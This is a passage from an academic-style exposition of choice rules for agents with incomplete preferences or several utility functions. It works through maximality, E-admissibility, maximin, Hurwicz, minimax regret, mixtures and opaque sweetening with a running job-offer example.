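Under the extra distribution, each bet has an expected value of 0.2. Under every other distribution in the sets, the last bet has a lower expected value than at least one of the others. E-admissibility permits the last bet only if the agent's set includes the extra distribution, but maximality permits the same options from every menu with either set.

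Whether this is a defect depends on what the set represents. If the agent's attitudes include a definite set of functions beyond its preferences, maximality leaves out some of those attitudes. But if the set is only a way of writing the preferences down, maximality leaves nothing out. E-admissibility then has a problem, because the options it permits can depend on which of several sets that represent the same preferences a theorist uses.

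### The case for the compromise

A maximalist can also defend C directly. Someone who can't say how much pay matters compared with free time might sensibly take the job that does tolerably well on either view. The corresponding option in version 1 is to decline both gambles. Levi reports that Walley would let an agent choose this option because its minimum expected value is the highest. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin would require the agent to choose it.

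Levi thinks an agent may use caution only to choose among E-admissible options. If the menu is A and C, he would let a cautious agent choose C. If B is also available, the agent must choose A or B, even though each scores 0 on one of the utility functions.

Uncertainty about the right weight isn't enough to justify C. If the agent assigned probabilities to the possible weights and maximised expected value, the expected values of A and B would still add up to 10, so at least one of them would be worth 5 or more, compared with 4 for C. To favour C, the agent would also have to care about how badly it does on the less favourable function, and treat a score of 4 on pay as comparable with a score of 4 on free time. Levi's case against C doesn't depend on that comparison, because C isn't best under any weighted average, whatever units each function uses.

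Seamus Bradley defends maximality more modestly. He suggests treating a choice rule only as a way to reject bad options, so a rule that permits C need not recommend it. He agrees that maximality permits too much, but doubts that E-admissibility is an improvement. Suppose the ten-toss bet pays a tiny bonus whatever happens. Both rules then permit it alongside the £1 bet on a single toss, because the bonus makes it the better bet if the coin never lands heads.

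### Which utilities count

Whether a compromise may be chosen depends heavily on which utility functions are admissible. Suppose the menu contains A, B and a compromise that scores k on both u1 and u2.

| Admissible utilities | E-admissibility permits the compromise if |
|---|---|
| u1 and u2 only | k is at least 10 |
| All weighted averages of u1 and u2 | k is at least 5 |
| Every ranking that preserves the agent's preferences | k is above 0 |

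For any given k, the agent's preferences among the three options are the same in every row, and maximality permits the compromise if k is above 0. With only u1 and u2, E-admissibility would reject a job that scored 9 out of 10 on both pay and free time, because A does better on pay and B on free time. That seems a good reason to admit the averages, and Levi requires sets of probabilities to include all their averages. *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices* (Decadt, Erreygers and colleagues, 2022) drops this requirement.

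Allowing averages can also have odd results, as in a medical example from Seidenfeld and colleagues. Two experts disagree about whether a patient has an allergy, which determines the better of two treatments. They also disagree about whether it will be sunny, but both think the weather has nothing to do with the allergy. A third plan is to choose the treatment according to the weather, which reduces the payoff by 0.01.

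| Plan | Expected utility, expert 1 | Expected utility, expert 2 | Expected utility, average of the two distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Let the weather decide | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Expert 1 thinks that allergy and sunshine are each fairly unlikely, and expert 2 thinks that each is fairly likely. Averaging their distributions creates a correlation between allergy and sunshine that neither expert believes in. E-admissibility rejects the weather plan if the set contains only the experts' own distributions, but permits it if the set also contains the average. Maximality permits the plan in both cases, because the plan beats each treatment according to one of the experts.

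The last row of the table of compromises reflects a general result. In 1930 the mathematician Edward Szpilrajn proved that any transitive strict preference with gaps can be extended to a complete ranking. On a finite menu, we can put any undominated option x at the top of such a ranking. We place x first, then repeatedly choose the next option from those that no other remaining option beats. An option always gets its place before anything it beats, so the ranking preserves all the agent's preferences. (If the agent is indifferent between some options, they can share a place.)

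For the job offers, this procedure can produce the ranking C, A, B, D, A-minus, which respects both of the agent's preferences. If every such ranking counts as an admissible utility, the two rules permit exactly the same options. Every undominated option is best under at least one of these rankings, and a dominated option can't be top of a ranking that preserves the preference against it.

Levi accepts this result but thinks the agreement costs too much, because it discards everything in the utility functions except the order in which they rank each pair. In his view, an admissible ranking should also extend to lotteries in the way that expected utility theory requires. That rules out putting C first. The agent prefers an even lottery between A and B, which is worth 5 on both functions, to C, so any expected-utility ranking that respects this preference must put A or B above C. (Adding such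 lotteries to the menu also makes the two rules agree.)

### Testing an option

When the admissible utilities are weighted averages, a linear program can test whether an option is E-admissible. A linear program maximises a weighted sum of variables under constraints that are also weighted sums. Utkin and Augustin developed the test for probabilities, but it works the same way for weights on utility functions. To test x, we look for non-negative weights w1 to wm on the functions u1 to um that solve this problem:

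- Maximise z = w1 + … + wm.
- Keep z no greater than 1.
- For every other option y, keep w1 × u1(x) + … + wm × um(x) at least as large as w1 × u1(y) + … + wm × um(y).

Setting every weight to zero satisfies the constraints, so the problem always has a solution. The option is E-admissible if and only if the largest possible z is 1.

For C, the comparison with A requires 4w1 + 4w2 ≥ 10w1, which simplifies to 4w2 ≥ 6w1. The comparison with B requires 4w1 ≥ 6w2. Adding these gives 4(w1 + w2) ≥ 6(w1 + w2), or 4z ≥ 6z, which is possible only if z is 0, so C fails. A passes because w1 = 1 and w2 = 0 meet every constraint and give z = 1.

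Maximality is usually easier to check than E-admissibility. With n options and m utility functions, it takes n(n − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons on m scores each, and no optimisation. For the five job offers, that means ten comparisons, whereas E-admissibility takes five linear programs. It therefore makes sense to find the undominated options first and run a linear program only for each of those, as *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* suggests. This removes D and A-minus and leaves three programs to run.

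The advantage can disappear when constraints define the set of functions, as when an agent knows only upper and lower bounds on some probabilities. Utkin and Augustin note that with m states, such a set can have as many as m! extreme points, which is over three million for ten states. Listing them all may be impractical. The alternative is to solve a linear program for each pairwise comparison. Maximality can then require more programs than E-admissibility, though smaller ones.

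Decadt and colleagues handle a different case, where we know only that the agent rejected certain options from certain menus. If the agent follows E-admissibility and rejected x from a menu of x, y and z, then under each of its distributions either y or z must be better than x. Which one is better can vary between distributions, so the method considers both possibilities and solves a separate program for each. Every further rejection multiplies the number of cases by the number of options that could be better than the rejected one, so long records can take a lot of computation to process.

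### Two axioms that conflict over C

Jasper De Bock's *Archimedean Choice Functions* gives axioms for both rules when the agent has a set of probability distributions. The rules share a core set of axioms, including one that adding the same gamble to every option on a menu should not change which options the agent may choose. Each rule requires one further axiom of its own.

The extra axiom for maximality is that the choice rule is binary, meaning it permits x from a menu if and only if it permits x against each other option separately. The extra axiom for E-admissibility is mixingness. If the agent is sure that some positive combination of several gambles is better than nothing, mixingness requires it to be sure that at least one of those gambles is better than nothing, though it need not know which.

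When applied to utilities, the two axioms conflict over C. Exchanging C for A changes the scores by +6 and −4, and exchanging C for B changes them by −4 and +6, so the two exchanges together would add 2 to each score. Mixingness then requires at least one of the exchanges to be an improvement, so the agent must reject C. But a binary rule must permit C, because the agent may choose it when the only alternative is A and when the only alternative is B. De Bock proves that a choice rule with the common core can satisfy both axioms only if it maximises expected utility under a single distribution.

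Seamus Bradley rejects a closely related requirement, that an agent who would reject an option if mixtures were available should also reject it when they are not. He sees no reason why options missing from the menu should matter. The same doubt applies to mixingness here, because the agent can take only one job and so can't make both exchanges.

### How far an option qualifies

Under both rules an option is either permissible or not, but C comes closer to being E-admissible than a worse compromise would. *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin, 2018) proposes a way to measure how close an option comes. An option x is Eε-admissible if, for each rival, we can choose a permissible distribution under which x does at least as well as that rival, with all the chosen distributions within a distance ε of each other.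 If ε is 0, the rule is E-admissibility, and if ε is large enough, it is maximality.

The same idea applies to weights. C is at least as good as A only if the weight is at most 0.4, and at least as good as B only if the weight is at least 0.6, so the two weights must differ by at least 0.2. If C were unavailable, the corresponding limits for D would be 0.3 and 0.7, a difference of at least 0.4. In a similar example, Jansen and colleagues use this measure to argue for one compromise over another when neither is E-admissible.

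Jansen and colleagues also measure how securely an E-admissible option qualifies. Its maximal extent is the greatest distance between two distributions under which it is best. This can be misleading if the set of these distributions is long but thin, so they add a uniform extent, based on the largest region of a standard shape that fits inside the set. In their example, one option is best when the probability of a certain state is between 0.5 and 0.8, which gives it a maximal extent of 0.3 and a uniform extent of 0.15. Another is best when the probability is between 0.3 and 0.5, which gives it extents of 0.2 and 0.1. Linear programs can calculate both measures, and Jansen and colleagues suggest that a larger extent is a reason to prefer an option.

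These measures are less suitable for sets of utilities, because they depend on the units. A is best at weights from 0.5 to 1, so its maximal extent is 0.5. If we multiply every u2 score by 100, A is best only at weights above about 0.99, and its maximal extent falls to about 0.01. The agent's preferences have not changed, and A and B are still the only E-admissible offers.

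## Rules based on worst cases, best cases and regret

Maximality and E-admissibility compare options under one admissible utility at a time. Other rules reduce each option to one or two numbers, such as its lowest and highest values across all admissible utilities, and compare those. Their main attraction is that most of them leave fewer options than maximality does. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) calls choice among undominated actions the "fundamentally hard part" of decision making under uncertainty, and presents maximin and minimax regret as two ways to find an action that works "uniformly well".

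### The five rules

Let low(x) be the lowest value that any admissible utility function gives to x, and let high(x) be the highest. An option's regret under a utility function is the difference between its value and that of the best option on the menu.

- Interval dominance permits x if high(x) is at least as great as low(y) for every y on the menu.
- Maximin permits x if no option has a higher low value.
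- Maximax permits x if no option has a higher high value.
- The Hurwicz rule permits x if no option scores higher on α × low + (1 − α) × high. The number α, from 0 to 1, is the weight on the worst case.
- Minimax regret permits x if no option has a smaller largest regret.

For the job offers, the extremes always occur at a weight of 0 or 1, because an offer's value changes linearly with the weight.

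| Option | Low | High | Hurwicz score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 10 − 10α | 10 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 10 − 10α | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| A-minus | −1 | 9 | 9 − 10α | 11 |

Interval dominance rejects only D, whose highest value of 3 is below C's lowest value of 4. It keeps A-minus, even though the agent prefers A, because it compares A-minus's value when only pay counts with A's value when only free time counts. No single utility function gives both values. The employer could take up to 6 points off both of A's scores and the rule would still permit the result.

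Troffaes points out in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* that interval dominance needs only two bounds for each option, while maximality needs a calculation for every ordered pair of options. With 100 options, that means 200 calculations instead of 9,900. Interval dominance never removes an undominated option, so it can serve as a quick first filter before a stricter rule.

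Maximin picks C, and maximax permits A and B. The Hurwicz rule picks C if α is above 0.6, permits A and B if α is below 0.6, and permits all three if α is exactly 0.6. Minimax regret picks C, which is 6 points behind A when only pay counts and 6 points behind B when only free time counts.

Maximin, maximax and the Hurwicz rule are completions, because they fill the agent's preference gaps by ranking every option on one scale. Under maximin, for example, A and B tie, but B beats A-minus, a slightly worse version of A, just as it would if the agent were indifferent between A and B. This is a concern for POST, which depends on the agent keeping its preference gaps between trajectories of different lengths. Minimax regret also ranks every option on a menu, but an option's regret depends on the other options available.

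### How the rules are related

A maximax option is always E-admissible. The utility function that gives the option its highest value can't give any other option a higher one, so the option is best under that function. An undominated option always survives interval dominance, because if high(x) is below low(y), every admissible utility ranks y above x. Setting ties aside, we therefore have this chain, in which each rule permits everything that the one before it permits:

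maximax → E-admissibility → maximality → interval dominance

Maximin, the Hurwicz rule and minimax regret also pick undominated options, except when there are ties. If y is better than x under every admissible utility, y has a higher low value, a higher high value and a smaller largest regret. But maximin, for example, permits C even though C-plus beats it, because both have a low value of 4. Discarding dominated options before applying the rule prevents this.

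But maximin can pick an option that no admissible utility ranks top, as it does with C. Similarly, in Troffaes's coin example, maximin picks bet 5, which pays 2.35 whatever happens, although only bets 1, 2 and 3 are E-admissible. Bet 5 also minimizes maximum regret, at 0.53. The Hurwicz rule picks bet 5 only if α is above 5/6, bet 3 if α is between 1/7 and 5/6, and bet 2 if α is below 1/7. Someone who agrees with Levi about C therefore has to reject maximin and minimax regret as general rules, and can accept the Hurwicz rule only for some menus and weights.

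Apart from ties, narrowing the set of admissible utilities can only remove options from those maximality permits. Troffaes notes that E-admissibility and interval dominance share this property but maximin lacks it. For example, if the agent decides that pay deserves a weight of at least 0.5, offer A's lowest value rises from 0 to 5, and maximin selects A instead of C.

### The need for a common scale

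When an agent has one utility function and several probability distributions, every value is on the same scale. But expected utility theory does not provide a common scale for several utility functions, because adding a constant to a utility function, or multiplying it by a positive number, does not change the preferences it represents.

Suppose the menu is A, B and C, and we rescale only u2.

| Rule | Original scores | 10 added to u2 | u2 multiplied by 10 |
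|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | C | A | C |
| Maximax | A, B | B | B |
| Hurwicz with α = 0.7 | C | A | B |
| Minimax regret | C | C | B |
| Maximality | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| E-admissibility | A, B | A, B | A, B |

Adding 10 to u2 gives A a score of 10 on both functions. A's lowest score is now 10, compared with 4 for C and 0 for B, so maximin picks A. Regret doesn't change, because the differences between options stay the same. Multiplying u2 by 10, however, raises A's largest regret to 100 and C's to 60, while B's is still 10, so minimax regret picks B.

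Neither change affects maximality, since the agent's preferences stay the same. E-admissibility is also unaffected, because an average of u1 and the rescaled u2 ranks the options the same way as an average of the original functions at some other weight. But if all five offers are available, adding 10 to u2 makes interval dominance reject A-minus and keep D, whereas it originally did the opposite.

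Defenders of these rules therefore have to explain where the common scale comes from. If an agent can say how many points of free time are worth a point of pay, it seems to have little reason for a preference gap between A and B.

### Putting the utilities on one scale

One proposal is to scale every utility function from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Concepts for Decision Making under Severe Uncertainty*, use this normalization for maximin, maximax and a Hurwicz-type rule. They point out that without it, the set of utility functions would contain shrunken copies of each function that express the same preferences on a shorter scale.

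Jansen and colleagues add a threshold δ, which they call granularity. Whenever the agent prefers one outcome to another, an admissible utility must separate the two by at least δ. This prevents differences too small to notice from deciding a choice. They acknowledge that an agent's δ may be hard to find out. They suggest raising δ until the chosen rule ranks two options, then asking the agent whether utility differences smaller than δ can be ignored. If the agent says no, the options remain unranked.

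The results depend heavily on which outcomes define 0 and 1. Suppose the menu is A, B and C, and on each function we score the best option 1 and the worst 0. If we normalize only u1 and u2, C scores 0.4 on both and maximin picks it. But the averages of u1 and u2 are admissible too. At equal weights, A and B are worth 5 and C is worth 4, so normalizing this average gives A and B a score of 1 and C a score of 0. All three options now have a lowest score of 0, so maximin permits them all, and so does minimax regret. The two rules agree whenever the highest score on the menu is 1 on every function, because an option's regret is then 1 minus its score.

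Normalizing by the menu also means that adding an option nobody would choose can change the choice. Suppose we normalize only u1 and u2, and the menu gains a dreadful job that scores 0 on u1 and −100 on u2. A's normalized free-time score rises from 0 to about 0.91, because the new job is now the bottom of the scale. Maximin switches from C to A, even though all three original offers are at least as good as the new one on both functions.

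A better method is to assign 0 and 1 to two outcomes that all the admissible utilities rank worst and best. Averages then stay on the same scale, and adding options to the menu doesn't change the normalization. Jansen and colleagues assume that such outcomes exist when they calculate the bounds. But someone still has to decide which outcomes to include. If the worst conceivable job scores 0 on both functions and the best scores 10 on both, minimax regret picks C. If the best instead scores 10 on u1 and 100 on u2, it picks A. The agent's preferences among A, B and C are the same in both cases, so the different picks come from the normalization.

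### An argument for assuming the worst

Even if the scale is not in dispute, an agent needs a reason to judge options by their worst case. *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) derives maximin from assumptions about how an agent should fill its preference gaps. The agent has one utility function, several probability distributions and two rankings, one objective and one subjective. A choice is objectively rational if the agent can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others can't convince the agent that it is wrong. The objective ranking may have gaps, but the subjective ranking is complete and guides the agent when it has to choose.

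Two axioms connect the rankings:

- Consistency: if X is objectively at least as good as Y, it is also subjectively at least as good.
- Caution: if an uncertain option is not objectively at least as good as a sure one, the sure one is subjectively at least as good.

A stronger version of Caution, Default to Certainty, makes the sure option strictly better in such cases. Bet 3 in the coin example shows how this leads to maximin. Its expected value ranges from 2.28 to 2.70, depending on the chance of heads.

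1. Compare the bet with a sure payment of 2.28 or less. Every distribution ranks the bet at least as high, so by Consistency the agent does too.
2. Compare it with a sure payment above 2.28. At least one distribution ranks the payment higher, so by Default to Certainty the agent prefers the payment.
3. The agent therefore values the bet at exactly 2.28, its lowest expected value. The same reasoning applies to every bet, so the agent ranks all bets by their worst case.

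The caution here comes entirely from Default to Certainty. Someone could equally propose the opposite default, on which the agent prefers the uncertain option unless the sure one is objectively at least as good. The agent would then value the bet at 2.70, and the same argument would lead to maximax. The objective ranking doesn't favour either default, since it doesn't rank the bet against any payment between 2.28 and 2.70.

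Gilboa and colleagues describe Caution as "a much more demanding assumption" than Consistency. They accept that maximin can be extreme when the set contains every distribution that fits the evidence, and discuss dropping Caution. The agent might then apply maximin to a smaller set. If its subjective ranking also satisfied the usual independence axiom, the set would shrink to a single distribution. Girlanda's *From Preferences to Choice* (2014) lets the agent consider several ways of filling its gaps, which it must then combine, and shows that its attitude to them affects the final ranking.

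The argument also assumes that the agent has no preference gaps between sure outcomes. That assumption fails for the job offers, which are all sure outcomes. C is no more certain than A, so Caution gives no reason to prefer C to A.

### Caution about which utility to use

The argument can be extended to agents with several utility functions when outcomes are sums of money. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015), in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, consider an agent who always prefers more money to less but is unsure how to value risk. Under each admissible utility, a lottery has a certainty equivalent, which is the guaranteed sum with the same utility as the lottery. The agent ranks lotteries by their lowest certainty equivalents. If a lottery offers an even chance of $0 or $10,000, and its certainty equivalents range from $3,500 to $4,500, the agent will pay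 at most $3,500 for it.

This solves the scale problem, because rescaling a utility function doesn't change the sure sum that matches a lottery. In an earlier model by Fabio Maccheroni, the agent instead uses the lowest expected utility, so even a sure sum can have several values. But the sure-sum method requires every utility function to increase with money, so it can't handle u2, which gives pay no weight and under which no pay rise could make up for lost free time.

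The caution again comes from an axiom that defaults to certainty. If the agent's original preferences don't rank a lottery at least as high as a sure sum, the agent takes the sum. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that if the original preferences satisfy the standard axioms except completeness, the only cautious way to complete them is to rank lotteries by their lowest certainty equivalents. *Single-crossing dominance* (2019) describes the same ranking as the least risk-averse one that is at least as risk-averse as every ranking in the set.

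Part of the case for this model is that people seem drawn to certainty. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, 80% of 95 subjects preferred a sure 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000. Yet more than half made that choice and also preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second pair is the first with every chance of winning cut to a quarter, so no single expected-utility function fits both choices. A cautious agent with two utility functions can make both, because one function gives the lower certainty equivalent in the first case and the other gives it in the second. *Caution and Reference Effects* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2022) uses the same combination of caution and uncertainty about utility to explain loss aversion and the endowment effect, in which people value things more once they own them.

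A critic can accept this evidence about how people choose while denying that they should choose that way. Under the independence axiom, mixing two lotteries with a third, in the same proportions, should not change how they compare. The agent's original preferences satisfy this axiom, but their cautious completion may not. Someone who thinks rationality requires independence will deny that gaining completeness justifies violating it.

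### Axioms for the Hurwicz rule

The Hurwicz rule allows less extreme attitudes. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026) uses it to model a central planner's choices, partly because it works from a set of distributions without requiring a probability distribution over that set. But Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq (2020) explain in *Objective rationality foundations for (dynamic) α-MEU* that the weight α is hard to interpret if we can observe only the agent's choices.

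In one example, there are three possible states. One agent thinks the probability of the first state is between 1/6 and 5/6 and uses an α of 0.75. Another thinks it is between 1/3 and 2/3 and uses an α of 1. Both consider the other two states equally likely. Both agents value a bet that pays 1 in the first state at 1/3, and they make the same choices between all other options, so an observer can't tell whether an agent is very uncertain and fairly cautious or less uncertain and completely cautious. But if both agents learn that the third state is impossible and update each of their distributions, they value the bet at about 0.44 and 0.50 respectively.

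Frick and colleagues solve this problem by bringing back the preference gaps. Like Gilboa and colleagues, they give the agent an objective ranking with gaps and a complete subjective one, and they show that the two rankings together determine both α and the set of distributions. They replace Caution with security-potential dominance, which requires the agent to prefer one option to another if it has both more security (in effect, a better worst case) and more potential (a better best case), judged by how each option compares objectively with sure outcomes. The axiom doesn't require caution, so α can take any value.

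A critic can deny that only the extremes matter. Suppose the agent knows nothing about which of three states will occur. One option pays 10, 1 and 1 in the three states, and another pays 9, 9 and 0. The first has a better worst case and a better best case, so the Hurwicz rule prefers it whatever α is. But it pays only 1 more than the second option in the first and third states, and 8 less in the second state.

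### Axioms for minimax regret

Maximin and minimax regret share most of their axioms. Puppe and Schlag's *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (2006) builds on a 1954 result by John Milnor and compares the two rules when an agent has no probabilities for the possible states. Both rules are cautious because of Convexity, the axiom that if an agent is indifferent between two options, an even mixture of them is at least as good as either. In the proof for maximin, the other axioms establish that only an option's best and worst payoffs matter, and adding Convexity shows that only the worst does. An optimist who follows maximax would reject Convexity.

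Adding an option to the menu never changes how the existing ones compare under maximin. It can change how they compare under minimax regret, unless in every state some existing option is at least as good as the new one, so that the best outcome used to measure regret stays the same. But minimax regret satisfies the full independence axiom when the agent faces an unavoidable background risk, while maximin does so only if that risk is the same in every state.

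Both results also need the Symmetry axiom, under which relabelling the states makes no difference. If we treat u1 and u2 as the states, Symmetry implies that scores of 10 for pay and 0 for free time are as good as the reverse. Someone who denies that the two scales are comparable will reject this. Puppe and Schlag show that Symmetry can have no effect even with an agreed scale. Suppose one plan pays 0 in a recession and 20 in a boom, another pays 1 and 10, and every possible payoff in a recession is lower than every possible payoff in a boom. Maximin then depends only on the recession payoffs and picks the second plan. But a rule that applies maximin only to the boom payoffs also satisfies all of Milnor's axioms for maximin, and it picks the first plan. The axioms single out maximin and minimax regret only if the ranges of payoffs overlap. This is more surprising for minimax regret, which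 uses only differences within each state.

Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, brings several versions of minimax regret into one framework. Under minimax regret, adding an option to the menu can change how the existing options compare, which violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Stoye treats these violations as informative and proposes identifying the ambiguity an agent perceives with them. Critics who consider independence a basic requirement of rational choice will see them as a defect in the rule. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) accepts the violations and adds axioms to one of Stoye's results, so that an agent's plans for the different data it might observe are also consistent with one another.

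One advantage of regret over worst-case value is that its zero point has a meaning. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) considers states that belong to the set of possibilities only to some degree, and multiplies payoffs by that degree. The extended version of minimax regret satisfies all the paper's tests of reasonableness, but the extended version of maximin fails two. If every payoff is positive, a state with a degree of 0, which isn't a possibility at all, still makes every option's worst case 0, so maximin can't distinguish between the options. Under minimax regret, the same state gives each option a regret of 0, which leaves its maximum regret unchanged.

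## When options can be mixed by chance

An agent with no preference between jobs A and B could flip a fair coin and take A on heads or B on tails. The coin flip is a mixture of A and B, meaning a lottery with those options as its prizes. Its expected utility is 5 on both functions, so an agent that ranks lotteries by expected utility prefers it to C. Once the coin flip is on the menu, C is dominated and maximality no longer permits it.

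The coin doesn't have to be fair. A lottery that gives A with probability p scores 10p on u1 and 10 − 10p on u2, so it beats C whenever p is between 0.4 and 0.6. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, describes an academic who has to book a restaurant without knowing whether his guest prefers meat or vegetarian food. One restaurant specialises in each, and a third serves both but less well. The academic may prefer choosing one of the specialists at random to booking the third.

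### Why maximality and E-admissibility agree on convex menus

A menu is convex if it contains every mixture of its options. Under strict dominance, an option on a convex menu is undominated if and only if it is best under some weighted average of the admissible utilities. We already know that an option that is best under some average is undominated. The proof of the converse uses the separating hyperplane theorem. Suppose there are finitely many admissible utilities, u1 to um, and no option on the menu is better than x under all of them.

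1. For each option y, list the gains from exchanging x for y: u1(y) − u1(x), and so on up to um(y) − um(x). Let G be the set of these lists.
2. The expected utility of a mixture is the average of its prizes' utilities, so G is convex because the menu is.
3. Let P be the set of all lists with only positive entries, which is also convex. G and P have no member in common, because an option whose gains were all positive would strictly dominate x.
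4. By the theorem, a flat surface separates any two convex sets with no common member. So there are weights, not all zero, and a number c such that the weighted sum of the entries is at most c for every list in G and at least c for every list in P.
5. No weight is negative, because a list in P with a large enough entry in that position would then have a sum below c. And c is 0, because G contains the list of zeros (from exchanging x for itself) and P contains lists as close to zero as we like.
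6. Every exchange therefore has a weighted gain of zero or less. If we scale the weights to add up to 1, x is best under the resulting average.

For example, let x be the fair coin flip between A and B. Switching from x to A gains 5 on u1 and loses 5 on u2, switching to B does the reverse, and switching to C loses 1 on both. With equal weights, the weighted gains are 0, 0 and −1, so x is best, tied with A and B. No weights make C best, because switching from C to x gains 1 on both functions.

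### The trouble with zero weights

Under weak dominance, the equivalence can fail because of ties, such as the one between C and C-plus when pay has no weight.

We could require every weight to be positive, but that can exclude undominated options. Suppose jobs are scored x on pay and y on free time, and an agent can have any job with x² + y² ≤ 100. The job that scores 10 on pay and 0 on free time is undominated, because no other job pays as well. But if free time has any positive weight, some other job is better. With weights of 0.9 on pay and 0.1 on free time, for example, this job is worth 9, while one that scores about 9.94 and 1.10 is worth about 9.06.

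This happens only because the menu has a curved edge. If a menu consists of finitely many options and their mixtures, its edges are flat, and every undominated option is best under some set of positive weights. Evren attributes this result to Aumann. For curved menus, he cites a 1953 theorem by Kenneth Arrow, Edward Barankin and David Blackwell that, under suitable conditions, the options that are best under positive weights come arbitrarily close to every undominated option.

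Evren asks which preferences avoid the problem, so that maximising one function at a time finds all the undominated options of every convex menu and no others. This method is called scalarization, because it replaces several scores with one. He proves that it works if the set of utility functions is compact and the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when every function ranks it strictly higher. He also gives axioms that characterise such preferences, including one requiring that a strict preference still holds after sufficiently small changes to either lottery.

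The agent may then fail to prefer C-plus to C. Evren concedes that this is a normative disadvantage, but considers it acceptable for a theorem that serves as an analytical tool. The running example shows why it is hard to avoid. If the set of averages includes weights of 0 and 1, some functions give equal value to two options when the agent prefers one of them, but without those weights the set is no longer compact.

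His theorem also applies to menus without mixtures. An option is best under some admissible utility exactly when it would remain undominated if we added every mixture to the menu. E-admissibility therefore rejects C from the menu of A, B and C, just as it would if the coin flip were available. The Wald–Pearce lemma is a similar result in game theory. In a finite two-player game, a strategy is a best response to some belief about the opponent if and only if no mixture of strategies does better against everything the opponent might play. Utility functions correspond to the opponent's strategies, and weights to beliefs.

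### Having a coin and standing by it

A maximalist can reply that the coin flip may not be available. An agent without a source of chance has to choose from A, B and C, and Seamus Bradley's objection that options missing from the menu shouldn't matter still applies.

An agent that flips a coin to choose between A and B may not abide by the result. If the coin lands heads, the agent is due to take A, but if C is still available, maximality lets it switch because it has no preference between A and C. If it plans to switch to C on heads but keep B on tails, the plan is worth 2 on u1 and 7 on u2, and the agent doesn't prefer it to C. If it would switch either way, flipping the coin leads to C. The coin flip is therefore better than C only for an agent that will stick to the outcome. E-admissibility does more to prevent switching, since it forbids C while A and B are both available, but it permits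 the switch if B becomes unavailable when the coin lands heads.

An agent without a preference between options can randomize, letting chance determine the option, or simply select one. The economist Eric Danan examined this choice from a normative point of view in 2010. Here the coin flip is itself an option with its own place in the agent's preferences, as well as a way to break a tie among permitted options.

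### Opaque sweetening

The coin flip's scores of 5 and 5 are only averages. The agent will end up with either A or B, and it prefers neither to C. A puzzle called opaque sweetening raises the question of how much such averages should matter. In *Take the sugar*, Hare (2010) considers someone who prefers A+ to A and B+ to B, but has no preference between A and B+ or between A+ and B.

The job offers fit this pattern if we add B-minus, a version of B with slightly worse terms that scores −1 on u1 and 9 on u2. The agent must choose between two lotteries before a fair coin lands.

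| Lottery | Heads | Tails | Expected u1 | Expected u2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | A-minus | B-minus | 4 | 4 |
| Sweetened | B | A | 5 | 5 |

Under the unanimity rule used so far, the agent prefers the sweetened lottery because that lottery has higher expected utility on every admissible utility function. Another rule compares the prizes state by state, and the agent need not prefer the sweetened lottery if there is no state in which it prefers that lottery's prize. The agent has no preference between B and A-minus, or between A and B-minus, so this rule permits it to choose either lottery.

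The usual argument for preferring the sweetened lottery starts by reversing its prizes, so that it gives A on heads and B on tails. The reversed lottery is better than the plain one however the coin lands, and it offers the same chances of the same prizes as the sweetened lottery. An agent that cares only about its chances of getting each prize should therefore prefer the sweetened lottery to the plain one too. This follows from stochastic dominance, the principle that an agent should prefer a lottery that gives it better chances of outcomes it prefers.

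The argument for the state-by-state rule is that the agent would not prefer the sweetened lottery's prize if it knew how the coin had landed, whichever way that was, so it seems reasonable not to prefer the lottery now. Francis and Gustafsson (2025) reply in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* that we can't always adopt the attitudes we would have with full information. Suppose one lottery gives A on heads and A-minus on tails, and another does the reverse. The agent should be indifferent between them now, even though it will certainly not be indifferent once the coin has landed.

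They also show that preferences can form a cycle if we treat states without a preference as neutral and let the remaining states decide. Suppose that in three equally likely states, lottery F pays A, B and A-minus, lottery G pays A-minus, A and B, and lottery H pays B, A-minus and A. For each pair of lotteries, the agent prefers one prize to the other in only one state, so that state would decide, and the agent would prefer F to G, G to H, and H to F. This refutes one way of defending the state-by-state rule, but not the rule itself, which only permits a lack of preference.

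Francis and Gustafsson have a separate argument against the rule itself. It uses four lotteries over three equally likely states, and a dreadful job, E, that is worse than A and B in every way.

| Lottery | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | A | B | E |
| L2 | E | B | A |
| L3 | B | E | A |
| L4 | B | A | E |

Each lottery comes from the one above by swapping E with a better job between two equally likely states. The swap involves no preference gap, so the agent should not mind it. By transitivity, the agent is indifferent between L1 and L4. These have the same prize in state 3, so the agent can ignore that state. It therefore doesn't mind which of states 1 and 2 brings A and which brings B. It should then also be indifferent to reversing the sweetened lottery's prizes, so it must prefer the sweetened lottery to the plain one.

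A critic could object that if we assume the agent is willing to swap E with A, we assume most of what the argument is meant to prove. Francis and Gustafsson answer that this assumption covers only prizes the agent can compare, and that denying it would mean giving up almost all reasoning based on chances. The critic could instead reject the principle that lets the agent ignore states in which two lotteries have the same prize, but that would be a lot to give up to solve one puzzle.

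### Independence and Negative Dominance

The unanimity rule satisfies the independence axiom, which we can state for any lotteries f, g and h, and any probability α above 0 and below 1:

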